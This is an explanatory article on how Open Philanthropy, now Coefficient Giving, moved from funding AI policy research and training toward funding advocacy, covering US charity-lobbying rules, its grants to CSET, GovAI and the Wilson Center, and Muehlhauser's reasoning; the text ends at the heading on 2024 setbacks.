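# Open Philanthropy's move from AI policy research grants to funding direct advocacy

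## The funder, its donors and US rules on lobbying by charities

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that advises wealthy donors on where to give and arranges the grants. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It also funds AI governance, meaning the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. Most of the money comes from the couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and their foundation, Good Ventures. The early AI policy grants went to think tanks, academic centres and training. After 2023 some of the money also went to organisations that campaign for AI legislation. Some critics wanted far more campaigning, and others think one donor already has too much influence. Judging whether the campaigning displaced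 research or added to it requires looking at the grants, who pays for them and what US tax law lets each payer fund.

### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence and recommend them to donors of all sizes. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, to consider any giving opportunity in any sector. Its partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and a separate organisation on 1 June 2017.

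Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained why Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell. GiveWell wanted proven and scalable charities, while Open Philanthropy wanted important, neglected and tractable causes and was comfortable with debatable judgment calls. Karnofsky also did not want the newer project to damage GiveWell's reputation for thorough and fairly uncontroversial work. The two organizations remain close. According to GiveWell (2017), Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's.

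Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company (LLC) in 2017 rather than a private foundation, and that choice matters more for AI policy than the split itself. A foundation could have offered its donors a tax deduction for its running costs, but its staff would have had less freedom to spend time on opportunities outside ordinary charities, so Karnofsky and colleagues gave up the deduction. They had already recommended an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and a contribution to housing advocacy by Greater Greater Washington, a group without charity status. Karnofsky added that the company might one day recommend political contributions. The founders had therefore allowed for political spending well before Open Philanthropy funded campaigns on AI laws.

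The 2025 name change reflected a change in donors. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director writes that for most of its history the organisation operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts total funding for 2025 at over $1 billion. Good Ventures still supplied most of it, but over $200 million, about a fifth, came from other donors. With the renaming, each programme also became a fund that outside donors can join, and a page of featured grants for each fund replaced the central database.

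### Who recommends and who pays

Coefficient Giving uses "recommend" to mean investigating a grant and advising a donor to make it. The donor decides and pays. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out the usual steps. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior staff. If they like it, an investigation follows, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator then writes a fuller case, and senior staff and leadership decide whether to give "conditional approval". The recommendation goes to a payer only after that approval, and the payer checks that the grant is legal and makes its own formal decision.

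Coefficient Giving's grants come from the Good Ventures Foundation and from donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which a donor suggests gifts. Coefficient Giving also has its own public charity, Coefficient Giving Advisors, and a social welfare organisation, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund.

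Payers have funded more than 99.5% of the grants that reached conditional approval, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. The donors probably influence which grants get to that stage, rather than approving everything automatically. Tuna chairs the board of the LLC, and Moskovitz sits on it with Hassenfeld and Berger. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, which predates the renaming, Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff. An older Open Philanthropy guideline called for at least 90% of a program officer's grantmaking to consist of grants that Karnofsky and Tuna could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to 10% could be made at the officer's discretion. A grant that Tuna and Moskovitz would dislike was therefore unlikely to reach a formal refusal. Good Ventures has also set its own limits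 on what it will fund.

Luke Muehlhauser was in charge of AI policy grants for most of this history. He joined in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He started as a research analyst, studying topics from forecasting to animal consciousness. His team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to a job advertisement that Jobera reposted. The separate technical AI safety team gave a similar amount that year, $157 million.

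In July 2026 Caleb Watney joined as managing director of public policy and took over the US part of the portfolio. Muehlhauser helped to recruit him. Watney had co-founded and co-led the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy supported from its early days. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Muehlhauser's team keeps AI governance and international policy and may still make some US grants, though the hope is that Watney will eventually take responsibility for all of them.

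### What a policy donor can pay for

Policy funding can support work that is far from any vote or very close to one. Six steps cover most of the range. Several of the examples come from housing and criminal justice, where Open Philanthropy was considering or funding political work in the 2010s.

1. **Research**, including the training of people to do it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which now trains AI safety researchers in cohorts of around 100.
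2. **Policy development**, which means working out a proposal in enough detail for officials to debate and implement it. The Institute for Progress does this on immigration, science funding and AI.
3. **Training officials.** A course that taught congressional staff how developers test an AI model would belong here.
4. **Advocacy**, or trying to persuade officials or the public to adopt a policy, with or without a particular bill in view. Berger, then the program officer for US policy, made small early grants to California YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") and to the first conference of the movement to build more housing.
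5. **Lobbying for a named bill.** Coefficient Giving credits its housing grantees with leading the push for SB 79, a California law that it expects to allow many more homes.
6. **Election spending.** The possibility that Karnofsky raised in 2017 was support for district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform.

One think tank can take the first four steps in the same week. The steps also don't match tax law exactly, because the legal definition of lobbying excludes a good deal of advocacy, including some about named bills.

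### What counts as lobbying

According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), US tax law limits an organisation's political work more tightly as the tax benefits to it or its donors grow. Section 501(c)(3) charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts, receive the most favourable tax treatment. They may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates at all. Some of them are private foundations, which are generally funded by one person, family or company, as the Good Ventures Foundation is. The rest are public charities, which have wider support and face looser rules.

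The regulation that defines lobbying for most of these purposes is eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator, a legislator's staff or an official who helps to shape legislation. It must refer to specific legislation and take a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is addressed to the public, and here there is a further condition: the message must also encourage people to act, for instance by telling them to contact a legislator or by naming the undecided members of a committee. An article in a newsletter that praises a pending bill and recommends its passage is not lobbying if it stops there. (Ballot measures are an exception. The voters are the legislature in that case, so an appeal to them is direct lobbying.)

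The rules are looser still for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", which may argue for a position if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. In one of the regulation's examples, a study finds a pesticide extremely harmful, supports a Senate bill to ban it and names the undecided senators on the committee. The study does not count as lobbying because it is fair about the pesticide's advantages. It would lose the exemption if it added even one sentence asking readers to write to those senators. A fact sheet that omits the contrary evidence does not qualify for the exemption.

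A report can also become lobbying later. Suppose an organisation takes a view on a bill in a report and then mails the report out with a request to contact Congress. If it wrote the report mainly for that purpose, the cost of the report counts as grassroots lobbying, but only the part paid in the six months before the mailing. If the organisation paid $1,000 in January and $500 in February, then mailed the report on 1 August, it counts only the $500 from February. If it had first distributed the report widely without the request, it would count only the cost of the mailing.

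Two other exclusions matter for AI. First, discussing broad social problems is not lobbying if it avoids the merits of a specific proposal and does not urge people to contact legislators. This exclusion covers most teaching of officials. Second, lobbying concerns only legislatures. In a December 2004 letter, the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, confirmed to a charity that the special limits on foundations do not apply to contact with executive branch officials about regulations (IRS 2004). A think tank can therefore press a government department for stricter rules on AI chips all year without lobbying in this sense, but giving a senator's staff a one-page note in favour of a bill on the same subject is lobbying.

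### What a private foundation may fund

A private foundation that spends even a small amount on lobbying faces a penalty tax. But it may give general support, meaning money for any of the recipient's work, to a public charity that lobbies, as long as the grant is not earmarked for lobbying. The IRS defines earmarking as making a grant with an oral or written agreement that the money will go to lobbying.

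The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it tries, as a small part of its work, to influence a state's mental health laws. The foundation gives it general support with no instructions attached and owes no tax, even if the charity later spends that grant on lobbying. The reasoning is that the charity already answers for its lobbying under its own limit, so the funder does not have to.

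For a grant to a particular project, the foundation obtains a signed budget and may give no more than the part that is not lobbying. If a $500,000 project includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000 and need not ask who pays the rest. It can therefore fund all the research behind a campaign and leave the charity's other donors to fund the lobbying. If the charity lobbies more than it budgeted, the foundation still owes no tax on the grant for that year, but it now has a reason to doubt the next budget.

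Many foundations have been more timid than the rules require. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Reaffirms Grants to Charities That Lobby* reported a complaint by the group Charity Lobbying in the Public Interest that foundation executives, and often their advisers, assume that funding charities that lobby is illegal. Such grants are legal, so the law alone cannot explain why a funder would support only research. The same rules make it hard to tell from a grants record whether a "general support" grant paid for lobbying, because a private foundation has a good legal reason not to specify.

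### How much a charity may lobby

A public charity that receives a grant has its own lobbying limit. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities, a vague test that depends on the facts of each case. Under section 501(h), the charity can choose a numerical limit instead by filing a short form. That limit depends on its "exempt purpose expenditures", roughly what it spends on its charitable work in a year. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale: 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of everything above $1.5 million, up to a ceiling of $1 million. Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, spending on grassroots lobbying may not exceed a quarter of the overall limit.

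A charity that spends $3 million a year can spend up to $300,000 on lobbying. The first $1.5 million gives an allowance of $225,000, and the other $1.5 million adds 5%, or $75,000. The charity can use the whole $300,000 for direct lobbying, but at most $75,000 for grassroots lobbying.

The lobbying allowance reaches its ceiling when 5% of spending above $1.5 million equals the remaining $775,000. That takes another $15.5 million of spending, or $17 million in total, which matches the IRS table.

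| Annual spending | Lobbying limit | Of which grassroots, at most | Limit as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | $56,250 | 15% |
| $3 million | $300,000 | $75,000 | 10% |
| $10 million | $650,000 | $162,500 | 6.5% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 2% |

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. A charity with $3 million of spending would owe $25,000 if it spent $400,000 on lobbying. A charity that lobbies excessively over a four-year period can also lose its tax exemption, a far worse penalty. The $1 million ceiling was still in force in June 2026, when the law firm Venable described it in *Lobbying* (2026).

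The scale favours small charities, and a group with a handful of staff can spend a fifth of its budget on lobbying. Because so much advocacy does not count as lobbying, even a 10% allowance leaves room for more advocacy than it might seem. The limits are restrictive for large organisations and for those that exist mainly to pass bills.

### The 501(c)(4) and the Action Fund

An organisation of that kind is usually a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4). The IRS allows it to lobby without limit, even as its primary activity. It may also do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. Groups whose main purpose is elections fall under section 527. They include super PACs, which may raise and spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates.

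A private foundation is a poor source of money for a 501(c)(4). It must make all reasonable efforts to ensure that the recipient does not spend the grant on lobbying, and the grant agreement must forbid it. The foundation cannot give a 501(c)(4) the simple general support grant that it can give a public charity. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, itself a 501(c)(4), can give general support to another 501(c)(4) or pay for lobbying directly. The Good Ventures Foundation can do neither, so money for lobbying has to reach the Action Fund from another source.

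Community foundations are a second route for funding lobbying. According to the IRS, those that are public charities may earmark grants to other charities for lobbying, but the grants count against their own lobbying limit. That makes it hard for a foundation subject to the $1 million ceiling to fund a large programme.

A campaign with two legal arms can receive two grants. In criminal justice, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended one grant to ASJ Action, paid through a 501(c)(4), and another to the affiliated Alliance for Safety and Justice, paid through a 501(c)(3). Anyone who checks only one payer's grants will miss the other grant.

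Money from the Action Fund also has drawbacks for a grantee. A public charity has to show that enough of its support comes from a broad public. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* warns that grants from the Action Fund or the Good Ventures Foundation do not help with this, unlike grants from the donor-advised funds. When a grant to a US nonprofit involves lobbying, the staff also ask when and where the law will require the grantee to disclose its funder.

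The Action Fund is older than the LLC. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* collects its tax filings from 2016 onwards, which show that it spent $58.6 million in 2024 across all causes, including AI. Its directors that year were Tuna (president), Berger (chief executive), Divesh Makan (secretary), Moskovitz, and Karnofsky, who had left Open Philanthropy's staff in April. Tom Van Loben Sels was treasurer. The fund paid none of them. Tuna, Moskovitz and Berger also sit on the board of the LLC, whose staff recommend the grants.

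## The case for funding research and training first

In its first years of work on AI policy, Open Philanthropy mostly paid for studies, seminars and careers. Luke Muehlhauser explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post from the end of 2020, when Joe Biden was still president-elect. His subject was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and what a donor could do to make its arrival go better. The argument has four steps:

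1. Hardly anyone knows which policy goals would improve the outcome.
2. A law that looks protective could turn out to do harm.
3. A chance of doing harm lowers the expected value of a grant more than an equal chance of achieving nothing.
4. So a funder should pay first to find out which goals are good, and for the people and advice that governments will need in any case.

The step about expected value is just arithmetic, and the others were at least plausible in 2020.

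### Not knowing whether a law would help

Muehlhauser called the problem "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether a goal would do good or harm even if achieved. He asked whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. He was equally unsure about speeding up AI, which might make politics less of a fight over how to divide wealth by raising economic growth, but might also leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. He had no concrete list of good goals because his team was still changing its mind about what effects different actions would have.

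Karnofsky had already raised this worry in 2016, writing in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that government regulation of AI at that point would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. It might slow down systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or drive research underground or abroad. Karnofsky also worried that people whose job was to think about the misuse of AI would want attention for their subject, and that this attention could lead to bad regulation and make AI researchers hostile to any discussion of the risks.

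There also seemed to be time for research and training. Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, and thought it quite plausible that it was more than a century away. He thought philanthropists were unusually good at supporting new fields slowly and steadily, and he preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios. A trained expert is useful whether the right policy turns out to be strict regulation, light regulation or none, whereas a campaign for a particular bill is useful only if the bill is good.

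### The arithmetic of harm

In an example Muehlhauser gave, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of producing −100 units, leaving a 40% chance of nothing, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units. Each unit then costs twice as much, $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

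If the chance of success stays at 40% and the chance of harm is *h*, the expected value is 40 − 100*h*. It reaches zero when *h* is 40%.

| Chance of harm | Chance of no effect | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 30 units | $33,333 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 30% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 0 units | none to buy |

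A funder that insisted on at least one unit for every $40,000 would refuse the grant once the chance of harm passed 15%, well before the bottom row. This is why, as Muehlhauser explained, sign uncertainty was often enough to keep a goal off Open Philanthropy's list of priorities. He had met the problem more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical AI safety research.

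A risk of failure lowers a grant's expected value less than an equal risk of harm. If a grant has an 80% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, its expected value is 80 when the other 20% is a chance of achieving nothing, and 60 when it is a chance of doing 100 units of harm. A high chance of failure can make a grant nearly worthless, but never worse than no grant. Open Philanthropy describes its approach as "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. This approach works much less well when unsuccessful grants do harm.

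The same numbers also provide the best argument for research. The grant in the bottom row has an expected value of zero. If a study showed in advance whether the policy was harmful, the funder would cancel the harmful campaigns and keep the good ones, raising the expected value to 40 units. Even a study that identified only half of the harmful cases would raise it to 20. On this view, research is most valuable when people disagree most about whether a policy is good.

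But the result depends heavily on the size of the harm, which Muehlhauser's example sets equal to the benefit. If the harm were twice as large, a 20% chance of harm would be enough to make the grant worthless. If it were half as large, the grant would keep a positive value even if every unsuccessful outcome were harmful. Muehlhauser did not estimate how bad a bad AI law would be, and without an estimate the arithmetic is not enough to decide whether to campaign for an AI law.

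### What the money bought

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly related to AI governance, and roughly estimated that 22 of them went almost entirely to that work. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen gave the same explanation for the early grants, which was that Open Philanthropy funded academic research, new institutions and talent because of the uncertainty. It also deliberately funded people who disagreed with each other about the risks, which makes sense for a funder that does not yet know who is right.

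In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the reasoning. Open Philanthropy expected that people would demand government action more often as AI advanced, and that officials would need good advice because the effects of that action would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It also thought the national security community paid too much attention to staying ahead of rivals, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can make an arms race worse. CSET was to follow technology in other countries, write briefings with practical options, and prepare people for policy jobs.

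By the measures that can be counted, CSET did what its funder had paid for. Within about three years, it had more than 50 full-time staff, and many former employees had moved into government policy posts. CSET (2023) reported more than 300 briefings, more than 50 reports and eight testimonies for 2023. Open Philanthropy had said it would reconsider its support if CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny, who had previously run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, went on to lead the RAND Corporation, a much larger think tank, but the funding continued, including the $38.9 million over three years recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

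Those figures measure activity, and evidence that officials made better decisions is harder to find. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny, credited a few CSET analysts with helping to change opinion ahead of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put billions of dollars into American semiconductor research and manufacturing. That is CSET's own account. Even if it is right, someone who takes sign uncertainty seriously would still have to ask whether chipmaking subsidies reduce or increase the risks of transformative AI.

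The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of the work of the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Open Philanthropy supported him at Yale in 2017 and then recommended £323,646 for his research at Oxford on the global politics of advanced AI. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, GovAI began in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in June 2021. In May 2020, GovAI received $450,000 for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*. A later Open Philanthropy grant of about $2.5 million over two years paid for research and a "talent pipeline" into the field.

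Muehlhauser's argument centred on which goals would help if someone achieved them, and he expected GovAI to work on that question. Dafoe published a research agenda for the field in 2018, and GovAI also helped people enter it. Helen Toner, for example, left Open Philanthropy to study the Chinese AI industry in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate, then joined the founding team of CSET. By 2025 she was its interim executive director, according to CSET (2025). Her career is the kind a talent pipeline is supposed to produce, but it also shows how small the field was, since the funder, the research centre and the think tank drew on some of the same people.

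In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 over two years for a series of in-depth AI seminars at the Wilson Center, a Washington policy forum that Congress founded in 1968. The seminars were meant to inform policy discussions and to find and support experts who could influence them. Two more grants followed in 2020, of $368,440 and $496,540. By the end of that year congressional staff, executive branch staff and some members of Congress had attended the seminars. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* records a further $2 million over two years for training aimed at congressional staffers and other policymakers, ultimately to give policymakers more access to technical expertise.

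The training became an established programme, with separate series for congressional and executive branch staff and, from the summer of 2024, advanced courses that alumni could apply for (Wilson Center, *Artificial Intelligence Lab*). Participants joined the alumni network by attending at least five of a series' six sessions (Wilson Center, *Tech Labs*). Although the centre had avoided campaigns, President Trump ordered it in March 2025 to shrink to what the law requires. A team from the Department of Government Efficiency arrived soon afterwards. *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank* (Bravender, 2025) reported that most staff went on leave, fellows received termination notices and the centre cancelled its events. The people it had trained kept their knowledge, but the funder could no longer rely on the centre to train more.

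In March 2020 Open Philanthropy spent $593,540 on flexible support for individuals to study or explore careers in AI policy. Its *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* does not list the recipients' names or later jobs, so outsiders cannot judge the results. A later fellowship programme, which placed people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks from 2022, was far more visible and drew criticism for that reason.

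These grants clearly trained people, built institutions and produced advice. There is much less evidence that they produced the knowledge Muehlhauser wanted most, which was knowledge of which policies would do good.

### Nunn-Lugar as a model

Muehlhauser began his post with a success from another field that led to a law. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Under the Nunn-Lugar Act of that year, the US paid to secure and dismantle them. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

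The Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation had funded the groundwork. Carnegie's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) traces its grants on avoiding nuclear war back to 1983, and MacArthur also funded the field for years. Both supported a study by Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the state collapsed. Soskis (2013) collected accounts from the people involved in what followed for *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case study on Open Philanthropy's site.

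In mid-November 1991 Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had to withdraw a proposal to help the Soviet Union, because Congress saw it as foreign aid and the White House did little to support it. Six days later, on 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Carter presented his study, then stayed behind with three of the senators' aides to draft a bill. Two days later he gave the same briefing to a bipartisan group of 16 senators, and Nunn and Lugar asked for their support. Before the end of the month the Senate voted 86 to 8 for the measure, which provided $500 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

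A foundation-funded researcher went from a study to a draft bill in a single breakfast meeting, which a funder's president had arranged. This was at least policy development, and the meeting comes close to what US tax law now treats as direct lobbying. A donor who admired this story could not consistently think that good philanthropy ends with funding research.

Muehlhauser wanted to fund "practice and influence" as well as research, and his list of priorities included "research and advocacy" for goals that his team had come to believe in. His examples were better methods for making sure that advanced AI systems behave as intended, and wider awareness of how hard this is. He cited Nunn-Lugar only to show that governing a technology can have a very large effect, not to recommend arms control for AI. The 2020 position therefore allowed advocacy, provided the funder had good reason to think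 the goal was right. On the evidence of this post, the later grants for advocacy were not a reversal of principle.

The history also supports the research-first view in one respect. Carter had a study ready when Congress needed one because Carnegie and MacArthur had funded the field for most of a decade. One of Carter's Harvard colleagues later said that Congress might have lacked the content for its response without the study, and that the researchers could never have turned their ideas into law without the senators' legislative skill. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, Nunn and Lugar "vigorously lobbied" for the act. The foundations did not have to pay for a campaign, since two powerful senators were already running one, but a funder of AI policy cannot count on similar allies in Congress.

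How much the foundations mattered is uncertain. Nunn had worried about Soviet weapons before he saw the study, and Soviet officials had come to Washington that autumn to ask for help. Soskis concluded that a similar law might have passed without philanthropy, though almost certainly not as fast. The case is also hard to apply to AI because there was little doubt about whether Nunn-Lugar would do good or harm. Some senators disliked sending money to Moscow, but it was hard to argue that guarding warheads would make them less safe. The example shows how valuable research can be when people already agree on the goal and need a plan, but it offers much less guidance to a funder who doubts whether the goal is good.

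### What waiting could cost

Speed mattered in 1991 because Congress was about to go into recess and the Soviet Union dissolved in December. Soskis thought a delay might have made the difference between secure and unsecured nuclear material. The arithmetic of sign uncertainty compares a campaign today with no campaign, so it does not account for a campaign that comes too late.

Suppose a grant with a 20% chance of harm is worth 20 units today, and a few years of research would identify all the harmful cases, making the grant worth 40. Waiting is better unless there is more than a 50% chance that the opportunity will disappear in the meantime. If the research would catch only half of the harmful cases, the later grant is worth 30 units, and a one-in-three chance of losing the opportunity cancels the benefit of waiting. These figures ignore the cost of the research. The case for waiting is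 therefore strong when research is informative and the opportunity will last, as Karnofsky could reasonably believe in 2016, but it weakens quickly if AI advances faster than the research.

Staying out of legislative fights also doesn't stop governments from legislating. In 2016, Karnofsky thought premature regulation was "already a live risk", and wanted to support credible institutions that could say when regulation was a good idea and when it was not. If officials are going to act anyway, a funder that stays silent leaves the drafting to people who may care less about catastrophic risks. Having no law also has consequences, and nobody has shown that they are good on balance.

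It is also uncertain whether funding research does more good than harm. When it funded CSET, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the new think tank might draw attention to AI and so cause premature regulation, though it trusted CSET to communicate carefully. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* states that one purpose of the seminars was to "raise the salience of AI policy" in Washington, which is very close to the effect Karnofsky had feared. These grants carried some risk of harm, though probably less than a campaign for a badly designed law would.

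The weakest part of the 2020 argument is that it doesn't say when to stop researching and start advocating. Muehlhauser made advocacy depend on finding goals that would probably do good, but he set no date for choosing them and no standard for how much evidence would be enough. Five years after the first grants, he still had no concrete list. A person could accept everything he said about the uncertainty over whether regulation would help or harm, and still conclude that the funder should pick a few modest policies, such as requiring developers to test their most powerful systems, and start arguing for them. Whether that was right depended on how likely those particular policies were to do harm, which can't be judged from a general doubt about "tighter regulation".

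## Why the funder began to support policy advocacy

In April 2023 Muehlhauser published the list of policy goals that he had lacked in 2020. The list is the closest there is to a starting point for the funder's support of advocacy, because Open Philanthropy never announced a move from research to campaigning or published a full argument for one. Its reasons are scattered across that list, three annual reviews, a series of articles for donors, Muehlhauser's informal remarks and several job advertisements. Some of these sources give reasons for advocacy directly, while others explain only why AI deserved more money, so outsiders have to infer what that meant for campaigns.

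### The twelve ideas

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) listed policies that he guessed would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Most of them concern "frontier" models, the most capable ones, which a law could identify by the computing power used to train them.

| | Idea | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control exports of frontier models and restrict some remote access to them | Yes |
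| 2 | Require security features on cutting-edge chips | Yes |
| 3 | Track those chips and license large clusters of them | Yes |
| 4 | Require a licence to develop frontier models | Yes |
| 5 | Require strict information security for those models | Yes |
| 6 | Require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor | Yes |
| 7 | Fund certain kinds of research on controlling, understanding and testing AI | No, it needs public money |
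| 8 | Fund research on defensive information security | No, it needs public money |
| 9 | Exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law, within narrow limits | No, it gives permission |
| 10 | Require reports of certain AI incidents | Yes |
| 11 | Clarify developers' liability for harm | Indirectly, through damages |
| 12 | Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly | Only if the government requires them |

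Seven of the twelve items on this list are rules that companies would have to obey, so a funder that wanted most of the list could not get it through voluntary commitments. Binding rules do not always need a new law. The US Commerce Department, for example, issued the October 2022 chip export controls under existing powers. But requiring a licence to develop frontier models would almost certainly take an act of Congress, so a campaign for that requirement would probably involve lobbying.

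Muehlhauser thought AI justified "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He thought this even though he believed that the US generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of fast innovation. He also published because people kept asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI.

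A list like this reduces uncertainty about whether a grant would help or harm, because it breaks one broad question, whether "tighter regulation" helps, into narrower ones that people can study. A licensing system, for example, seems more likely to drive AI development abroad than a duty to report accidents is. In the 2020 example, cutting the chance of harm from 30% to 10% would triple a grant's expected benefit, but Muehlhauser claimed no such figure. He wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that they could do net harm in many ways, and that as far as he knew none was detailed enough to implement immediately. Listing a policy doesn't make it safer without analysis behind it, and he left out most of his reasoning.

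In a footnote, he explained that a year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chipmaking, but now weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind back. The CHIPS and Science Act funded such subsidies. If CSET's analysts helped build support for it, then a research grant had already helped advance a policy that the funder's head of AI policy grants now leaned against, which weakens the case that funding research is the safe option.

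Outsiders also disagreed with Muehlhauser. The economist Tyler Cowen reposted his ideas in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), noting that Muehlhauser did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The idea about chips looked to Cowen like total surveillance of computing, and he expected it to drive activity underground, though he said he might have misunderstood it. Karnofsky had a similar worry in 2016.

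Muehlhauser's list was never official policy, and Open Philanthropy's newsletter shared it as his personal view. He disclosed that he was also an unpaid board member of the AI company Anthropic, held no shares in it and did not speak for it. But he ended by asking people with skills, networks or money to fill in a form if they wanted to develop or advocate any of the ideas, and he told them that other Open Philanthropy staff would see their answers. This suggests he was at least considering funding some of them.

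### More openings in 2023

The first institutional explanation came a year later in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024), which applied Open Philanthropy's three tests for any cause: importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, Berger wrote that he personally now expected AI to change the world more than he had previously thought. On neglectedness, he noted that the risks were now often in the news but still attracted little money from other philanthropists. On tractability, he pointed to a "raft of legislation", international meetings of senior officials and new government AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and Japan, and said that the range of policies people considered possible had widened a great deal.

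Tractability is the test most relevant to advocacy, because persuading officials is worth more when they are prepared to act. Berger also credited grantees with contributing to the British government's AI Safety Summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. Neither was a statute, and he did not describe what the grantees had done.

Another of his arguments applied to all spending on catastrophic risks, not just policy. The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of work on these risks, collapsed in late 2022 along with the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, so its estimate of future money for the field fell by more than half. It generally assumes that benefits rise with the logarithm of total spending, *F*, so the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/*F* and doubles if *F* halves. Open Philanthropy therefore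 planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants.

That calculation applies equally to a laboratory, a fellowship and a campaign, and Berger did not specify what the extra money should fund. Both calls for AI proposals that he mentioned were for research, one on testing AI agents and the other on forecasting the effects of language models. He was much more direct about laws in other fields, crediting grantees with helping to win housing reforms in California and Washington state. He also described Open Philanthropy as a major supporter of California's Proposition 12, a farm animal welfare law that voters had passed and the Supreme Court had just upheld.

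In the same review, Berger called it a mistake to have waited until 2023 to give lead poisoning a dedicated budget, when Open Philanthropy had been considering work on it since 2019. Each delay had seemed reasonable because more information was on its way. Berger did not apply this lesson to AI laws, but it is a good objection to any plan that sets no date for acting, like the one from 2020.

### The setbacks of 2024

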